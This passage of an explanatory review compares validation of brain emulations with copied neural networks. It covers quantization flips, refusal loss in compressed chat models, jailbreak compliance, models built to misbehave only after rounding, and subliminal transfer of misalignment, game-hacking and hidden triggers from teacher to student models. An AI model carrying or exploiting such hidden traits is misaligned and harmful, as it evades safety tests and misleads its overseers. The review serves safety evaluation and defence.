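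Zanichelli and colleagues use separate scales for what a model can do. A model reaches the top of these scales if it shows complex behaviour and a complete personality, responds correctly in situations unlike those used to build it, and learns over years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of their work, compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they represent connections well but have had limited behavioural validation. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard evaluation criteria. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as neural activity.

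In response to Eon's virtual fly, the Carboncopies Foundation called for agreed success criteria and suggested three questions to ask about a copied fly:

- Does its internal compass work as a real fly's does?
- Does its behaviour change with its internal state in the same ways?
- Does it have the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual?

The foundation says that if the answers are no, the result is a generic model and not an upload. It held a validation workshop in 2025 that included Shiu and Lappalainen, and it is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge on the same subject. Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and would ask others to comment.

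Researchers can also test the copying method where they already know the right answer. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest generating artificial brain tissue on a computer, producing virtual slices of it, and checking whether the reconstruction software recovers the original network. They also suggest building one model in as much detail as possible, then simplifying it step by step to see when its behaviour changes. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Koene recommended starting with simulated systems and stressed the need to stop small errors from accumulating.

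The Carboncopies Foundation points out that how strict a standard should be depends on what the copy is for. A copy for testing drugs might only need to respond as a typical brain would, but one meant to exercise a particular person's judgement would need that person's memories and would have to keep learning as they would. Neither Zanichelli's scales nor the foundation's three questions cover a copy that someone has sped up, duplicated or edited. Such a copy would need new tests after each change, and there would be no living original in the same condition to compare it with.

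## What copied artificial networks show

When a simulation built from a connectome fails, it is hard to tell which missing data caused the failure. Artificial neural networks don't have this problem. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and their developers have every weight in a file. Developers can copy the file exactly, store the weights less precisely to save memory, or train a second network to imitate the first one's outputs. They can also run the original alongside the copy and compare the two.

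### Exact copies

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested the simplest case with two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Chat models normally choose each word partly at random, so Kaya made them always choose the most likely one. Each model then wrote 100 replies twice from the same weights, and the second set was identical to the first.

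An exact copy of a network has all of the original's dispositions, including any that nobody has noticed, but copying them does not explain them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can use under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The programmer can then inspect every weight in the trained network and still not know how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

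Researchers have traced how language models produce some of their outputs. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with artificial networks they train to predict brain activity. According to a commentary in The Transmitter, "now we can't understand the model of the brain either".

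### A microprocessor with a perfect wiring diagram

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced every connection, much as biologists do to map a connectome. The map has 3,510 transistors, and a simulation built from it can run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check whether standard neuroscience methods would explain it correctly.

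Researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that only some games need while starting, but someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

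Recording the transistors' activity revealed little more. Some switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a visual neuron might, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined have no direct role in setting brightness. Whole regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were a by-product of the computation. Jonas and Kording learned more by reducing all the activity to six patterns, which let them identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Even so, their findings fell far short of the explanation of the chip that an engineering student learns.

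The simulation would have run just as well if nobody had known how the chip was organised, so it is a clear case of copying without understanding. But the simulation's builders did need to know exactly how a transistor behaves, and the chip has only one type of transistor. Jonas and Kording note that biologists don't yet have equivalent knowledge of each neuron. The chip therefore supports Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal only under their own condition that the modeller has all the necessary information.

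The chip also shows a limit of silencing experiments. If silencing a neuron has the same effect in a copy as in a living fly, the match is evidence that the copy is faithful, but it doesn't reveal what the neuron does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for artificial networks. It adds that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

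Jonas and Kording concede that a brain is not a processor and that they observed the chip only while games were starting up, which uses a small part of what it can do. The chip was also bound to have a short explanation, because people designed it. Lillicrap and Kording later argued that a trained network may not have one. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and a brain has to deal with a world far more complicated than Go. Lillicrap and Kording suggest studying how brains learn, since the rules of learning may be much simpler than the result. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues more hopefully that some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity should exist for any network, and for the brain, though it may not be satisfying.

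### Rounded and pruned copies

Engineers often shrink a model to run it on cheaper hardware. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 in a 4-bit copy), and pruning removes weights or whole layers. Engineers usually check the smaller copy by measuring its accuracy on benchmarks.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) examined individual answers as well as accuracy. They used six rounding methods to copy several language models and tested the copies on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes the researchers call flips. Only the gentlest method, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the network's activity at 16, caused almost no flips. When the researchers pruned a model with 13 billion weights, flips increased steadily as they removed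 more weights, while accuracy barely changed.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones, because a model's wrong answers are more often close calls, which rounding can reverse more easily. When a 70-billion-weight model answered four-choice questions correctly, the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by 0.76 on average. When it answered wrongly, the gap was 0.43. One 4-bit method changed 5% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

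Suppose such a model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Rounding would make 30 of the right answers wrong and change 53 of the wrong answers to a different option. If a third of those 53 changes, about 18, were to the right option, accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, even though 48 answers had switched between right and wrong.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for flips in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. If a reward model scores one answer above another by a margin $m$, and rounding adds a random error of typical size $\sigma$ to that margin, then

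$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 50% when the scores are equal, 16% when the margin equals $\sigma$, and 2% when it is twice $\sigma$. In tests of 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of the flips occurred below twice $\sigma$. The same study rounded a chat model that was acting as a judge. The copy changed 6.37% of the judge's decisions, 94 for the worse and 96 for the better, so its accuracy was almost exactly the same.

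Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the copy's job closely resembles the benchmark. Accuracy isn't enough for someone who trusts a model because of how it has behaved in particular situations. Larger models flip fewer answers, and most of the models in these compression studies are tiny by current standards, but even the 70-billion-weight model flipped 3 to 8% of its answers when compressed to 4 bits.

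### Changes in refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 rounded copies of six small models to see whether a copy that writes as well as the original also refuses harmful requests as reliably. In nine copies, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, text quality rose by 8.5 points and refusals fell by 68. Seven of the nine copies came from two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. A method that rounds less, to about 5 bits, never changed refusals by more than 3 points.

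Pruning can weaken refusals too. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that pruning 10% of Llama 3.2 1B led it to comply with 9% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Pruning 20% raised the figure to 14%.

Overall refusal rates can also hide changes in individual answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes what happens when a model's working memory of a conversation is rounded without changing its weights. With this memory rounded to 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.6% of harmful requests, up from 65.3%, but it complied with 12% of the requests it had refused before.

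Kaya's experiments help explain why the results vary so much. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original, and human labels suggested a larger increase. On another test, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training, down from 45.0% for the original. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Kadadekar, using other 4-bit methods and different prompts, found that copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often, so rounding doesn't clearly make this model safer or less safe.

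To check whether any errors of the same size would have the same effect, Kaya then calculated how much rounding had changed each weight, and either shuffled these errors among the weights or replaced them with random ones. Individual shuffled or random versions moved a model's behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated change in behaviour. Applying half of each real error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although its general language ability hardly changed. Knowing the typical size of the errors in a copied brain might likewise not be enough to predict how they would change its behaviour.

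Knowing part of the mechanism behind refusal was of limited help in predicting how copies would behave. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activity, meaning one pattern across many units. In Kadadekar's rounded copies this direction had barely changed, even in copies that had mostly stopped refusing. Its similarity to the original was above 0.97, where 1 would be identical. Kaya measured how far rounding pushed a model's activity along the direction, and this didn't predict changes in behaviour either.

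### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In distillation, developers train a student network on a teacher network's outputs. One would expect the student to miss whatever those outputs don't show. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits that its training data don't appear to contain. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, set out the design and repeated part of it:

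1. The experimenters give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, and train it on the remaining answers.
5. They ask this student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

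The student model names owls more often when its teacher model favours them. Cloud and colleagues also passed misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, from teacher to student, and got similar results when the training data were computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

The trait did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose giving the teacher its trait changed its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step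 that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying this change by $\Delta$ shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's:

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,|J\Delta|^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never pushes the student's weights in the opposite direction to the teacher's, even when the inputs are unrelated to owls. The argument would fail if the student started with different weights, because its $J$ would be different. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the trait will pass on, because the student may become more like the teacher in other respects.

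### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was stronger for politicians than for animals. Students of a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love that animal, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

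Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, suspected that subliminal learning came from LoRA, a training method that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small added adapter. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also weakened when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of replies with its training instructions, but in only 12.9% without them.

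*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about LoRA. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully retrained student did so 3% of the time. But with far more data, full retraining passed on the preference too. Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a small, fully retrained model. So LoRA makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't the cause of it.

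Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the runs in which a student was more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
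| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not strictly require a shared starting model, but it is usually small without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no effect between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

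Animal preferences are harmless, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more worrying traits from teacher models to students. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for male names. Another teacher always tried to cheat at computer chess by hacking the game. Its student, also trained only on numbers, tried to hack the game in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. In every experiment, the student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher.

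Copying a copy doesn't reliably remove a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows seven traits through chains of student networks, each trained on the previous one's output. When a trait reached the first student, it usually faded slowly or held steady in later ones.

### How far the comparison with connectomes holds

A compressed network has a small error in each parameter, but a connectome is missing many of the brain's parameters entirely. Giving every neuron in a fly simulation the same threshold is a little like extreme rounding, except that the modellers have to guess the value. Engineers who round a weight know its true value and can choose the nearest one available. They can also compare the compressed network with the original as often as they like, whereas scanning a brain destroys it.

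The percentages in these studies therefore don't indicate how often a copied brain would go wrong. Living brains may tolerate small errors better than these language models do. But an overall score can hide important differences in copied brains too, as it did for the 50 flyvis models.

The findings on subliminal learning apply less well to connectome models. The effect is strongest when the student starts with the teacher's own weights, but a fly model starts with only the wiring, like the student in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory. These experiments give no reason to expect that a connectome model trained on a fly's behaviour would pick up dispositions the fly never showed.

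### Checking a copy before deployment

Safety tests of an original model apply to an exact copy run with the same software and settings. A compressed copy needs its own tests, and Kaya's results suggest repeating them for every new version. Testers also need to know how much answers change for unimportant reasons. With Kaya's 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that compression has made a model more or less willing to cause harm, though they matter to anyone relying on those answers.

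Kadadekar proposes a first check that takes few resources and is based on changes in how a model words its refusals. The check flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 copies low risk. But Kadadekar designed it using the same copies, so other developers would have to recalibrate it.

Compression can also undo safety work. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which rounding restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained a model to forget. This is probably because such training changes the weights only slightly, so rounding can return many of them to their old values. An attacker could also exploit rounding. Kaya describes models that Egashira and colleagues built to behave well at full precision and badly after rounding.

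Developers who distil a model can't rely on removing suspicious text from the training data. They need to know which model produced the data and what faults that model has, and test the student for those faults. Starting the student from a different base model should reduce the risk. Ordinary tests could still miss a trait that appears only in response to a trigger, such as the switch to French, if nobody tries that trigger.

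Changing the training method may reduce subliminal learning, but the evidence is mixed. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the effect by penalising changes in the student's output probabilities, especially early in training. Feng and colleagues, however, found that penalising changes in the student's weights made the effect stronger.
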